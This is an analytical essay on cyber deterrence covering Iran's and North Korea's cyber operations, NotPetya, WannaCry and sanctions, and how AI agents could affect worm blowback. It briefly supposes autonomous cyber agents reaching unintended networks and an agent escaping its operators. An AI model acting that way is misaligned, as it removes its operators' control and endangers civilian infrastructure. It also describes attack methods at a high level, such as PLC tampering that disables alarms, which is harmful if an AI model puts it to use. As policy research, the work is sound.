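The United States began work on Stuxnet around 2006, as an alternative to bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Craig, whose thesis includes a case study of Iran, describes two versions. One, released by 2007, interfered with the valves that fed uranium gas into the centrifuges at Natanz. Between November 2009 and January 2010, the other made the centrifuges speed up and slow down until about a fifth of them broke. The plant's computers had no internet connection, so someone probably carried the software in on a device such as a USB stick.

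The Stuxnet worm spread far beyond Natanz but sabotaged only the equipment its makers had programmed it to recognise. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted making it. If they made it, then they, like Russia, are highly networked states that have released a worm. Their dependence on digital networks may have given them a reason to limit the damage so carefully.

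Craig found only three recorded Iranian cyber operations from before 2010, all crude. Between 2010 and 2012 Iran set up a military cyber defence command, a cyber council within the Basij militia and a Supreme Council of Cyberspace. Its reported cybersecurity budget grew from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015. Iran had at most one operation under way in any year before 2011, but 17 in 2015. Craig thinks Stuxnet set off this build-up, but he cannot separate the effect of Iran's new skills from that of its wish for revenge, because both appeared within a year or two.

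### Banks, an oil company, a casino and a government

Iran's first large campaign was a series of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. They began in December 2011, intensified in September 2012 and ended in mid-2013. The targets were 46 companies, mostly American banks, including Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians who worked for contractors of the Revolutionary Guards. The prosecutors said the attacks had locked hundreds of thousands of customers out of their accounts and cost the victims tens of millions of dollars. Craig interprets the September 2012 attacks as a response to the tighter sanctions the United States had imposed that June.

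In August 2012, malware called Shamoon destroyed data on more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Shamoon could spread on its own through shared folders, but only within a network that the attackers had already entered. Oil production continued. The attack has the highest severity level of any cyber operation in the dataset that Craig used.

The attack on the Las Vegas Sands casino company was more personal. In October 2013 its chief executive, Sheldon Adelson, suggested exploding a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. The following February, hackers who had entered the company's network through its Pennsylvania casino erased thousands of the company's computers. Press reports put the damage at about $40 million. The American intelligence chief publicly blamed Iran a year later.

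In July 2022 Iranian hackers encrypted files and erased disks belonging to the Albanian government, which had to take many public services offline. American investigators found that the hackers had broken in about 14 months earlier. Nikita Shah's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the attack as retaliation for Albania's hosting of Iranian dissidents. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in September, and within days Iranian hackers disrupted its border-control system.

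Craig's data, which end in 2016, contain 33 incidents that Iran started and 10 in which it was the victim. Iran's targets were the United States (13 incidents), Israel (11), Saudi Arabia (7) and Turkey (2). Iran attacked the United States most often, even though the United States scored 103 on Craig's index of latent cyber capability and Iran scored 58. Craig concludes that American power clearly did not deter Iran.

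However, Iran's most severe attack of the period hit a company in Saudi Arabia, a country that scored lower than Iran, while the American banks suffered outages but lost no data. That pattern would fit partial deterrence, though the Sands attack, which destroyed data in the United States, counts against it. Iran's attacks also multiplied over the same years in which its internet use grew quickly, whereas one would expect them to decline if dependence were the main influence.

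### June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off an air strike and approved a cyber operation the same day, according to *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakishima and Sonne, 2019). US Cyber Command wiped a database that the Revolutionary Guards used to choose which tankers to attack. *A Cyber Command Operational Update* (Chesney, 2019) adds that the operation damaged related military communication networks and that its effects lasted longer than American officials had expected.

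Early accounts, including DW's *US struck Iranian military computers* (2019), said that the United States had also attacked missile control systems, which American officials later denied. Iranian officials said the attack had failed, according to CFR's database entry *Attack on Iranian computer systems* (2019). If the American account is right, Cyber Command found a digital target that mattered to the Guards regardless of how many Iranians bank online.

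Iran's response in cyberspace was modest. C4ISRNET's *What to make of US cyber activities in Iran* reports that American officials warned of malicious Iranian activity on 22 June. Security companies told reporters that Iranian hackers were targeting American companies and agencies more often. But they had seen the increase begin earlier that month, after new American sanctions, so the increase is weak evidence of retaliation for the cyber operation. Iran is not publicly known to have carried out a destructive cyberattack on the United States later that summer.

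Iran's restraint did not extend to physical attacks. In July it seized a British-flagged tanker. In September, drones and missiles hit oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia, temporarily halving the country's oil output. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement. *The US Cyberattack on Iran*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, presents Iran's behaviour in the Gulf as an effort to build deterrence by showing that it could hit both shipping and the pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz.

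Chesney has argued that the cyber option gave both sides a way to avoid a wider clash, because it harmed Iran without forcing it to escalate. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* urges caution about relying on cyber operations this way. The Gulf attacks support that caution. The operation may have helped to avert an air strike in June, but the crisis continued by other means.

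### The twelve-day war of 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Cyble's *Iran Israel US Cyber Warfare Analysis* reports that Iran fired more than 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones over the next twelve days. Nextgov's *New research shows Iran's expansive cyber offensive during '12-Day War' with Israel* (2025) reports that within hours Iranian hackers were also sending phishing messages, defacing websites and claiming to have leaked stolen data. The security company SecurityScorecard analysed about 250,000 messages from 178 pro-Iranian groups that used Telegram to recruit, spread propaganda and organise attacks.

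Cyber activity did little damage in the war between Israel and Iran. Shah called its impact "markedly limited" in the Atlantic Council's *What the Israel-Iran conflict revealed about wartime cyber operations* (2025). RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* contrasts the mostly pro-Iranian defacements and leaks with Predatory Sparrow's more targeted attacks on Iran's financial system.

Iran's most useful cyber operations may have been those that supported its missile strikes. Its hackers took over internet-connected security cameras in Israel to see where missiles had landed and adjust later strikes, according to the Middle East Institute's *Digital Frontlines*. Iranian operators also used AI to impersonate Israelis on social media and spread defeatist messages in Hebrew, but the messages seem to have reached few people.

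### The war that began in February 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* forecast that much of Iran's response would come through cyberspace. Three days later, an analyst quoted in CU Times' *Iranian hacking groups go dark during US Israeli military strikes* (2026) called the government's digital retaliation "nonexistent". The attackers had used cyber operations from the start. According to Uren's *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (2026), the top American general said these operations had disrupted Iranian communications. Uren thinks such operations matter most in the first hours of a war.

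The most damaging confirmed Iranian operation hit Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, on 11 March. The hackers took control of the tool the company used to manage its devices and instructed it to erase thousands of them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, had a material effect on first-quarter earnings and affected some orders from Britain's National Health Service. Stryker had fully restored its operations by 10 April and expected no material effect on its full-year forecast, according to *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026).

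A group called Handala claimed the attack. It presents itself as an activist group, but the US Justice Department said that Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the website where the claim appeared. DomainTools' *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* (2026) assesses with high confidence that Handala belongs to the same operation as Homeland Justice, the name Iran used to claim the Albanian attack.

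Such groups often exaggerate. The table compares the hackers' claims in three cases with what the evidence supports. It draws on *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a review of the war up to 21 July by the security company SentinelOne.

| Target | What the hackers claimed or displayed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stryker, March | Specific totals for devices destroyed and data taken | Thousands of erased devices and weeks of disruption, but not Handala's totals |
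| American industrial controllers, from March | Images and videos that seem to show access to many control systems | Altered programs and displays, with disruption and financial loss in a few cases |
| California Water Service, June | The ability to interrupt the water supply | Access to billing data and a GPS system for field crews; no known disruption of water |

The industrial controllers are small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other agencies, reports that Iranian-affiliated hackers had been altering the controllers' programs at water, energy and local government sites since at least March. The hackers looked for controllers open to the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' own software. Some of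 their changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without operators noticing. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, a group affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards compromised at least 75 devices.

Israel's cyber chief, Yossi Karadi, counted about 1,600 hostile incidents in June 2025 and 4,800 during the 2026 war, according to The News International's *Israel accuses Iran of 'intensifying' cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (2026). The fighting lasted longer in 2026, so the totals do not show that the daily rate rose. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026), Karadi called some of the attacking groups very skilled but said, "we can handle them". In November the United Arab Emirates' cybersecurity chief said that Iran had also used data-erasing malware against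 his country to cause as much disruption as possible, according to Al Shouk's *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict* (2026). He was describing Iran's aim, and the actual disruption may have been smaller.

None of these accounts describes an Iranian tool that spread by itself from one organisation to another. The Stryker attackers used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, but the company said the file could not spread inside or outside its network.

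### Faster hackers, familiar methods

AI mostly helped Iranian hackers do what they already did. Recorded Future describes an attack on 11 April against Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service, by a group probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry. The group had used ChatGPT to improve a script that listed the company's databases and deleted them. SentinelOne thinks AI probably also helped write at least one of Handala's data-erasing scripts. In both cases people chose the target and ran the attack.

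AI may help more with finding targets. Recorded Future cites an experiment in which the security company CloudSEK used an AI agent to repeat Iranian hackers' research on American industrial systems. CloudSEK concluded that an attacker could list reachable systems with known default passwords in under five minutes. This suits Iran's approach, which relies on finding badly protected equipment.

In January 2026 the security company HarfangLab studied a campaign against Iranian human rights activists by hackers whose methods resembled those of a group aligned with the Revolutionary Guards. It found many traces of AI-written code, but judged that AI had not made up for the hackers' haste and lack of technical understanding.

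### Fear, poor access or better weapons?

Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, accepts that fear of escalation may partly explain why Iran never launched a spectacular attack on American infrastructure. The war was unpopular in the United States, and a cyberattack that killed Americans could have increased support for wider strikes on Iran. But he points out that this fear cannot explain why Iran's cyberattacks had so little effect on Israel. The two countries were already firing missiles at each other, so most cyberattacks would have been no more provocative.

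The attacks on industrial controllers also seem inconsistent with careful restraint, because disabling alarms and emergency shutdowns risks killing someone. Iran's leaders may not have approved each change, since Shah notes that the country's decentralised command gives operators considerable freedom. A government can fear escalation and still fail to make its operators cautious.

Tuncdogan puts more weight on access. He compares a serious cyber operation to espionage, because hackers may need months or years to study a target, get in and stay hidden. A state that begins this work only after a war starts faces defenders who are already looking for intruders. This would explain why Iranian activity was slight at first and grew more visible later. The Albanian operation followed 14 months of preparation, whereas Cisco Talos (2026) judged that the Stryker attack was probably opportunistic.

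The war also damaged what cyber capability Iran had. In CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, Shah lists the internet shutdown and the reported deaths of cyber commanders in Israeli air strikes among Iran's constraints. But poor access only partly explains Iran's record. SentinelOne reports that hackers working for the intelligence ministry had been inside the networks of an American bank and an American airport since early February, before the war. They installed backdoors and tried to copy data, but are not known to have destroyed anything. Perhaps Iran valued the spying more than an attack, or feared the consequences of attacking.

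Shah observes that missiles and drones were also quicker to use than cyber weapons and did more damage. This helps explain why Iran preferred them against Israel and the Gulf states, which its missiles could reach. Those missiles could not reach the American mainland, where cyberattacks were one of the few ways to cause harm directly, so a preference for missiles cannot explain why Iran did so little there.

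The best explanation differs by target. Against Israel, Iran had little to gain from restraint, but it lacked prepared access and had working missiles. Against the United States, it had a stronger reason to fear escalation but still attacked wherever it found an easy way in. Poor access probably mattered most, because it is the only one of the three explanations that fits both cases.

### How well does low dependence predict what Iran did?

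In 2017 Iran could have downloaded the leaked EternalBlue exploit as easily as North Korea did, yet no known Iranian worm followed. This difference is consistent with the low-dependence argument, but two other facts could each explain it without any fear of a cyberattack in return. Iran was then benefiting from the sanctions relief it had won in the 2015 nuclear deal, and its government did not rely on theft for income.

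The 2026 war fits the argument less well. A threat deters only if holding back avoids the punishment, and by March American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran regardless. A retaliatory cyberattack could have added little to the disruption from the government's own blackout, so Iran was temporarily closer to North Korea's position. Yet no one has reported that Iran released a worm. The main punishment it could still avoid was heavier bombing, and that threat does not depend on how many networks a country runs.

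This is an imperfect test, because the blackout also hindered Iran's own hackers, and they may have had no suitable worm to release. But by August Iran was threatening cyberattacks and cuts to the global internet if American strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). It was trying to use its opponents' dependence to deter them.

If poor access was the main limit in 2026, autonomous agents could change Iran's options more than any change in its dependence would. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that such agents would ease the shortage of skilled operators. That shortage also seems to have limited Russia in Ukraine, where its cyberattacks became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion. An agent could search many networks at once during a war instead of relying on access that hackers had prepared years before. It would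 be most successful against neglected systems, which Iranian hackers already look for.

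## Does the risk of blowback restrain a state with few networks?

An agent that looks for neglected systems will find them in friendly countries as well as hostile ones. Blowback could therefore restrain a state that has little to fear from retaliation. But a state with few networks has few machines for its own agent to damage, so the harm would have to reach it in some other way.

### How a worm harms its maker

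A worm threatens its maker because attackers and victims mostly run the same software. EternalBlue worked as well on a friendly country's unpatched computers as on an enemy's. Attackers and victims also share suppliers. A company in a hostile country may have an office in a friendly one on the same internal network, or sell parts to a factory there.

The maker can't count on being able to stop the worm either. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry's makers may have added its kill switch to keep some control over the spread, but a stranger triggered it first. Even then, WannaCry kept encrypting some machines, though more slowly, because firewalls or internet providers blocked the address it had to reach in order to stop. Defenders can use any switch they find, and even a secret switch needs a connection to every infected machine.

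Blowback can reach a state through its own systems, its patron, or the people and money it has abroad. North Korea has little exposure at home, though someone could carry a worm into its domestic network on a USB stick. It is more exposed abroad, through China, its programmers and hackers in other countries, and the cryptocurrency exchanges it steals from. Iran has much more to lose at home than North Korea does.

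### NotPetya

Russia's NotPetya is the best-documented case of a destructive worm that harmed the state behind it. Halstead and Righetti report that Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence (the GRU), began work on it in December 2016. The hackers broke into the systems behind M.E.Doc, accounting software that about 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used, and released the worm through that software on 27 June 2017.

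Inside a company's network, NotPetya spread to unpatched machines using two leaked American exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. To reach patched machines, it took passwords from the memory of computers it had already infected and used them to log in. It then encrypted files and the records a computer needs to start up, and displayed a ransom demand as a disguise, since victims had no way to recover their data.

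Unlike WannaCry, which searched the internet for new victims, NotPetya spread only within networks. That should have confined it to organisations that used Ukrainian accounting software, but some of those were foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had the software, M.E.Doc, on a single computer there, and the worm came close to wiping all of the company's data. One crucial backup survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline. Fortune (2018) reported that, by Maersk's own account, replacing the tens of thousands of computers and servers it lost cost as much as $300 million.

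The American drug company Merck had to stop production and borrow vaccines from a government stockpile, according to a year-end review by the Council on Foreign Relations. The review also raised the possibility that Russia wanted to frighten multinational companies out of Ukraine, in which case some of the foreign damage was deliberate.

Ukraine had about 500,000 of the roughly 670,000 infections, though these figures come largely from one anonymous expert's estimate. A Ukrainian official said the worm had wiped a tenth of the country's computers and that half of those could not be recovered. In Russia, the victims included the state oil company Rosneft, the country's largest bank, Sberbank, and the medical testing company Invitro. Fortune (2017) listed the Russian metal maker Evraz among the companies that reported an attack that day.

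Russia denied responsibility and pointed to its own infected computers as evidence. Blowback thus helped Russia deny the attack, but the denial did not convince other governments. Britain and then the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018. Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018) reported that the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised consequences. That June, the United States sanctioned five Russian firms and three executives over NotPetya and other campaigns, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Romanian companies hit by costly GRU-conducted NotPetya cyberattack*.

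### What it cost, and what it cost Russia

Estimates of the worldwide damage differ by a factor of more than ten. The security company Cybereason made an early count from company reports. Halstead and Righetti based one estimate on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm had cost his country 0.5 percent of its GDP, or about $560 million, but they gave more weight to an academic study by Crosignani and colleagues, which included losses among the victims' customers. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer added up losses for known victims. Halstead and Righetti also used his dataset of costly attacks.

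| Basis of the estimate | Worldwide damage |
|---|---|
| Losses that companies had reported by late 2017 | $1.2 billion |
| Ukraine's claimed loss, scaled by each country's infections and income | $2.6 billion |
| Losses traced to Ukraine and to known foreign companies | $4.9 billion |
| Direct losses of eight foreign firms, plus their customers' lost revenue | $9.1 billion |
| The same study, adjusted to include Ukraine | $17 billion |

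Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion. The minister's claim is the weakest basis, because the head of Ukraine's cyber police said at the time that such calculations were arbitrary. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer uses the same $560 million to argue that the worm hurt Ukraine much less than many people believe.

Johansmeyer also estimated Russia's own loss. Maersk lost about 1 percent of its yearly revenue, and Merck about 0.65 percent after insurance. The same shares of Rosneft's and Sberbank's revenue would be $880 million to $1.4 billion. Both Russian companies kept operating, so he took a fifth of the lower figure, about $180 million, and added $65 million for about 18 other victims, for a total of $245 million. He admits that the fifth is arbitrary, but even three times his total would be less than 0.05 percent of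 Russia's GDP. He concludes that the loss was too small to change Russia's strategy.

On this estimate, Russia suffered about 2.5 percent of the damage, compared with the 18 percent that the simple model assumed for a highly networked attacker. But the estimate leaves out any political consequences of disrupting large state-controlled companies. Johansmeyer is also an advocate, and his *Small and Unthreatening* (2026) urges military leaders to use offensive cyber tools more, partly because the damage from past worms was limited and reversible.

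NotPetya is also a poor guide to what a less confined worm would do to its maker. Russia's share was small partly because the worm arrived through Ukrainian software and did not spread across the open internet. A worm that chose internet addresses at random, as WannaCry did, would have hit Russia much more often.

### Why has Russia not repeated it?

Halstead and Righetti suggest that Russia's own losses may partly explain why it has released no worm since, but the record is less clear. Bad Rabbit, a smaller self-spreading ransomware attack, hit Russia hard in October 2017, four months after NotPetya, and Britain later attributed it to the GRU. If Britain is right, the losses in June did not make the GRU much more careful.

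After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, officials feared another accidental global outbreak. A year later, Russia's most aggressive cyberattacks had stayed inside Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russia's yearlong cyber focus on Ukraine* (2023). The main exception was an attack on the satellite company Viasat at the start of the invasion. The Next Web (2022) reported that the attack cut off tens of thousands of internet users across Europe and as far away as Morocco, and disconnected equipment used to control thousands of German wind turbines.

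The Next Web offers fear of such spillover as one explanation for Russia's restraint. Tech Monitor suggests that Russia may have feared widening the war, or wanted to save undisclosed software flaws for later. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022) instead explains why the attacks had so little military effect. Its reasons include Russia's limited abilities and Ukraine's strong defences, which could also have made another large worm harder to launch.

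Damage to Russian companies is therefore a weak explanation for Russia's restraint. Fear of widening the war is more plausible, because a worm that crippled European companies could have brought more Western support for Ukraine. Fear of how other governments would respond is a form of deterrence by punishment. Unlike the risk of damage to a state's own companies, it could also restrain a state with hardly any networks.

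### How willing are states to release a worm?

Halstead and Righetti treat blowback as one of several reasons for a state not to release a worm, alongside others such as diplomatic repercussions, better uses for an elite exploit, and missiles that would do more damage. They name North Korea as the most concerning state in their second tier because it has already released a destructive worm and its limited internet-facing infrastructure reduces the risk of blowback. They still consider another release unlikely.

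Their survey asked for the chance that at least one attacker of each type would be willing, within a year, to launch a data-damaging worm if it could. The table shows their own estimates and the median answers.

| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professional | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
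| Second-tier state, such as North Korea or Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Top-tier state | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered. With four experts, the median is the midpoint of the middle two answers, so replacing one respondent could have changed it a lot. Respondents received a short version of the research without Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, and could not discuss their answers. Halstead and Righetti also have low confidence in their figures for states.

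Some of the disagreement may come from the number of states involved. Halstead and Righetti's second tier contains 10 to 50 attackers, but their reasons for the 4 percent are almost entirely about North Korea. If the tier contained 20 states, each with an independent 4 percent chance of being willing, the chance that at least one would be willing would be about 56 percent, almost the same as the experts' answer. Halstead and Righetti say it might have been better to estimate the number of attackers separately.

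The historical record can also be read in very different ways. Halstead and Righetti assume that North Korea could have launched a major worm between 1998 and 2009, when much less skilled hackers were doing so. It launched none, so they infer a yearly chance of at most 8 percent. But if North Korea lacked the ability in those years, the absence of a worm isn't evidence about its willingness. It is known to have had a working elite exploit in the spring of 2017, and it released a worm within a month. Giving that episode more weight would lead to a much higher estimate, while giving more weight to North Korea's later success with targeted theft would lead to a lower one.

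The survey provides little evidence that lower exposure to blowback makes a state more willing to use autonomous cyber agents. Halstead and Righetti's figures for second-tier and top-tier states are almost the same, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. If there are 20 second-tier states and five top-tier ones, the superforecasters' answers imply a chance of about 1 percent for each state in both tiers. The experts' answers imply about 4 percent for each second-tier state and 8 percent for each top-tier one. The comparison is rough because the number of states is a guess and the second tier includes both North Korea and far more networked countries.

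### Would AI make blowback more or less likely?

AI could reduce blowback by helping a worm select its targets more precisely than Stuxnet did. A tool like the Toronto prototype, which examines each machine before attacking it, could in principle also check the language of the files or the owner's name and leave friendly organisations alone. A government that trusted such a tool would have one less reason to hold back. Highly networked states would benefit most because they have the most to lose from an indiscriminate worm, while the main benefit to North Korea would be avoiding damage to China.

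A worm that avoided every computer in China could still harm China's economy by stopping deliveries to Chinese factories. In the study by Crosignani and colleagues, $7.3 billion of NotPetya's $9.1 billion in damage was revenue lost by customers of the infected companies. A worm's choice of countries to spare would also help investigators identify the state behind it, because few governments would want to protect both China and North Korea. Defenders who noticed the pattern might disguise their machines as Chinese.

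AI could also increase blowback by making a worm less predictable. A conventional worm follows instructions that its makers can test in advance, but an agent that invents its own methods may reach networks they never considered. Dubber and Lazar expect competition between states to push governments into using military cyber agents before fully testing them. They also expect governments to design these agents to attack services such as electricity, fuel and water, so one mistake could be very harmful. A software agent that escapes its operators can continue for as long as it finds computers to run on, whereas an armed drone eventually runs out of fuel.

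More reliable code would not necessarily protect the attacker's allies. Halstead and Righetti point out that AI could remove programming errors that limit a worm's damage. A version of WannaCry without its accidental kill switch would have done more harm everywhere, including in China.

For early agents, unpredictability is probably the stronger effect. The agent in the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign sometimes invented data, and a worm with that fault could mistake a friendly hospital for a hostile one. Newer models may be more accurate, but the British tests measured whether they could break into a network, which doesn't require knowing whose side its owner is on. An unpredictable worm would also give a highly networked state a strong reason to wait and North Korea a weaker one, so the gap in restraint between them would grow until targeting became reliable.

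### Can China's exposure replace North Korea's?

China has the networks that North Korea lacks. If a North Korean worm would hurt China, and China would punish North Korea for it, China's exposure could restrain North Korea almost as well as North Korea's own exposure would. This requires China to work out who released the worm and be willing to respond, and North Korea's leaders to expect that response.

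WannaCry affected almost 30,000 organisations in China, including more than 4,300 educational institutions, as Soo, Ng and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. The owner of more than 20,000 petrol stations disconnected them from the network. By 14 May 2017, two days after WannaCry's release, China's emergency response centre had found that half of all infected internet addresses were in China, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017).

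The public reaction in China was directed at the United States. Tech Wire Asia's *US should take some blame for cyberattack* describes a China Daily article that put some of the blame on the National Security Agency, whose leaked exploit the worm used, and complained about American bans on Chinese technology companies. Some researchers had already linked the worm to North Korea. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' database of cyber operations, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom formally accused North Korea that December, but China did not join them.

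Beijing can put pressure on North Korea when it wants to. It voted for tougher United Nations sanctions three times between August and December 2017, in response to missile and nuclear tests. Any quieter Chinese response to WannaCry is harder to detect because China was increasing its pressure over those tests.

China may have had its own reasons for saying little. AsiaNews' *Beijing, schools and government offices hit by Ransomware* (2017) reported suspicions that the hackers responsible were working from China. The report, published within days of the attack, is weak evidence, but accusing North Korea would have raised questions about what Beijing allowed on its own territory. If North Korean hackers do work in China, Beijing could also punish North Korea by expelling them, without cutting off its food or fuel.

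Criminal hackers provide some evidence that states can restrain the attackers they tolerate. Halstead and Righetti describe Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines from 2008. It attracted so much attention that the Ukrainian group behind it never used it for a major attack. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested hackers over the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel network. These criminals had to fear the police where they lived, whereas North Korea's hackers work for their own government, so only those abroad face a similar risk. Russia also acted because the attack caused a diplomatic incident with the United States, not because it damaged Russia.

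The known evidence therefore suggests that China's exposure to blowback restrains North Korea much less than exposure of its own would. A networked state suffers blowback automatically, but harm to China restrains North Korea only if Beijing decides to punish it for that harm. North Korea may even have learned from WannaCry that Beijing would not do so, at least in public. A self-propagating AI tool that kept Chinese hospitals or fuel supplies offline for weeks might provoke a much stronger reaction. That prospect would restrain North Korea only if its leaders believed in it before they released the tool, so a private warning from Beijing would matter more than anger afterwards.

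## Can punishment outside cyberspace replace missing cyber targets?

If China will not punish North Korea for a worm, the worm's victims still can, and they don't have to use a cyberattack. North Korea has few networks, but victims could target its leaders' money and status, its army, or its hackers and programmers living abroad. Hurel and Mott argue for cross-domain deterrence partly because responses in kind work poorly between rivals with unequal vulnerabilities.

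The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argues in *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) that a leader or a small group decides whether to attack, so planners should threaten what those people value. That may be the public's welfare in one country and the leaders' own wealth in another, and a country's digital dependence is a poor guide to either.

In the simple model, this means raising X, the harm from cross-domain punishment, which leaves out sanctions that would stay in place anyway.

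### After Sony and WannaCry

Within four weeks of the Sony attack, the FBI blamed North Korea for it. President Obama called the attack costly "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war, and on 2 January 2015 he imposed sanctions on North Korea's main intelligence agency, two arms-trading companies and ten people. All three organisations were already under American sanctions, and officials did not claim that the ten people had taken part in the attack. But the order also carried a threat of further penalties, because it allowed the Treasury to penalise any North Korean official later.

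The United States took seven months to formally blame North Korea for WannaCry. When it did, White House adviser Tom Bossert admitted that the president had already used almost every available means of pressuring North Korea. Charges and further sanctions followed over the next three years. The table lists the main American responses alongside later operations that governments or investigators have attributed to North Korea.

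| Response | A later operation |
|---|---|
| Sanctions over Sony, January 2015 | Bangladesh's central bank, February 2016: $81 million |
| Public blame for WannaCry, December 2017 | Cosmos Bank in India, August 2018: about $13 million |
| Charges and sanctions against the programmer Park Jin Hyok, September 2018 | Upbit, a South Korean exchange, November 2019: over $40 million |
| Sanctions on three hacking groups, September 2019 | KuCoin, an exchange, September 2020: about $280 million |
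| Charges against Park and two others, February 2021 | Ronin, a network used by an online game, March 2022: about $620 million |

The sequence does not prove that the responses had no effect, since North Korea might have stolen more without them. Hurel and Mott stress that it is hard to trace a change in behaviour to any one measure, and they find it unclear whether deterrence has reduced the number or severity of attacks on essential services. The Defense Science Board had similar doubts about the Sony sanctions.

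No public report since 2014 describes North Korea erasing a large American company's data as it erased Sony's, which is consistent with a deterrent effect. But its hackers turned to theft at about the same time, which could also explain the absence of such attacks, since destroying data makes no money. They also went on to attack American hospitals with ransomware, so any restraint was narrow.

### Prosecutions, sanctions and seizures

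American prosecutors are unlikely to try Park while he stays out of reach, and North Korea maintains that he does not exist. They have had more success with people who help the country from abroad. In March 2021 Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to face money-laundering charges in the United States, and North Korea broke off diplomatic relations with Malaysia in response. In 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for helping North Korean programmers pose as American employees. Such cases make helpers scarcer and more expensive, but they hurt the helpers first.

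The Treasury has also sanctioned services that launder the money, which produced one of the few effects that anyone has measured. Tornado Cash is a program that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its deposits fell 68 percent in the 30 days after the Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. North Korean hackers moved to a service called Sinbad. When American authorities shut that down in November 2023, the hackers went back to Tornado Cash. A year later, an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the program's self-running code, because nobody owned or controlled it.

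Chainalysis estimates that North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts fell from about $1.7 billion in 2022 to $660 million in 2023, then rose to $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. Low cryptocurrency prices may explain much of the drop.

Seizures have improved. Investigators recovered about $30 million, or roughly 5 percent, of the Ronin money in 2022, whereas they and the industry froze nearly half of what North Korea took from Binance. American authorities can seize very large sums from criminals. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) credits the administration with seizing $15 billion from online scammers. To do the same to North Korea, authorities would have to reach the money before its hackers pass it to launderers.

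The Defense Science Board recommended making attackers lose more than they had hoped to gain. The Binance theft shows how hard that standard has become to meet. If North Korea kept only a third of the $6.3 billion, it gained $2.1 billion, nearly as much as its entire recorded trade with China in 2024, which was about $2.2 billion. The trade figure understates what Chinese fuel and food are worth to North Korea, but few penalties other than cutting off that trade would be large enough.

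Sanctions may strengthen the motive to steal. After the United Nations tightened its sanctions in 2017, North Korea's exports to China fell by almost 90 percent the next year. Foreign currency became scarcer, so each stolen dollar was worth more to the government. North Korea was already stealing before 2017, but in the model's terms, the sanctions may have raised B while leaving less to add to X.

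The most encouraging case involves China, a very different country. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing companies' secrets, and in August 2015 the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms. The following month, President Xi Jinping promised that China would not carry out such theft. The Defense Science Board reports that the theft declined but did not stop. Other causes may have contributed to the decline, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military.

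China had an enormous export trade to protect. Economic punishment therefore seems to work best against countries that are well connected to the world economy, and these tend to be well networked too. It is weaker against North Korea, where a substitute for retaliation in kind is most needed because there are few cyber targets.

Iran falls between the two. It sells oil, and it made concessions in 2015 to have sanctions lifted. But when the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry in September 2022 over the attack on Albania, Iranian hackers were disrupting Albania's border-control system at almost the same time.

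### Pressure through other countries

North Korea's leaders keep some of their assets where foreign regulators can reach them. In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and other banks dropped North Korean customers because they feared losing access to dollars.

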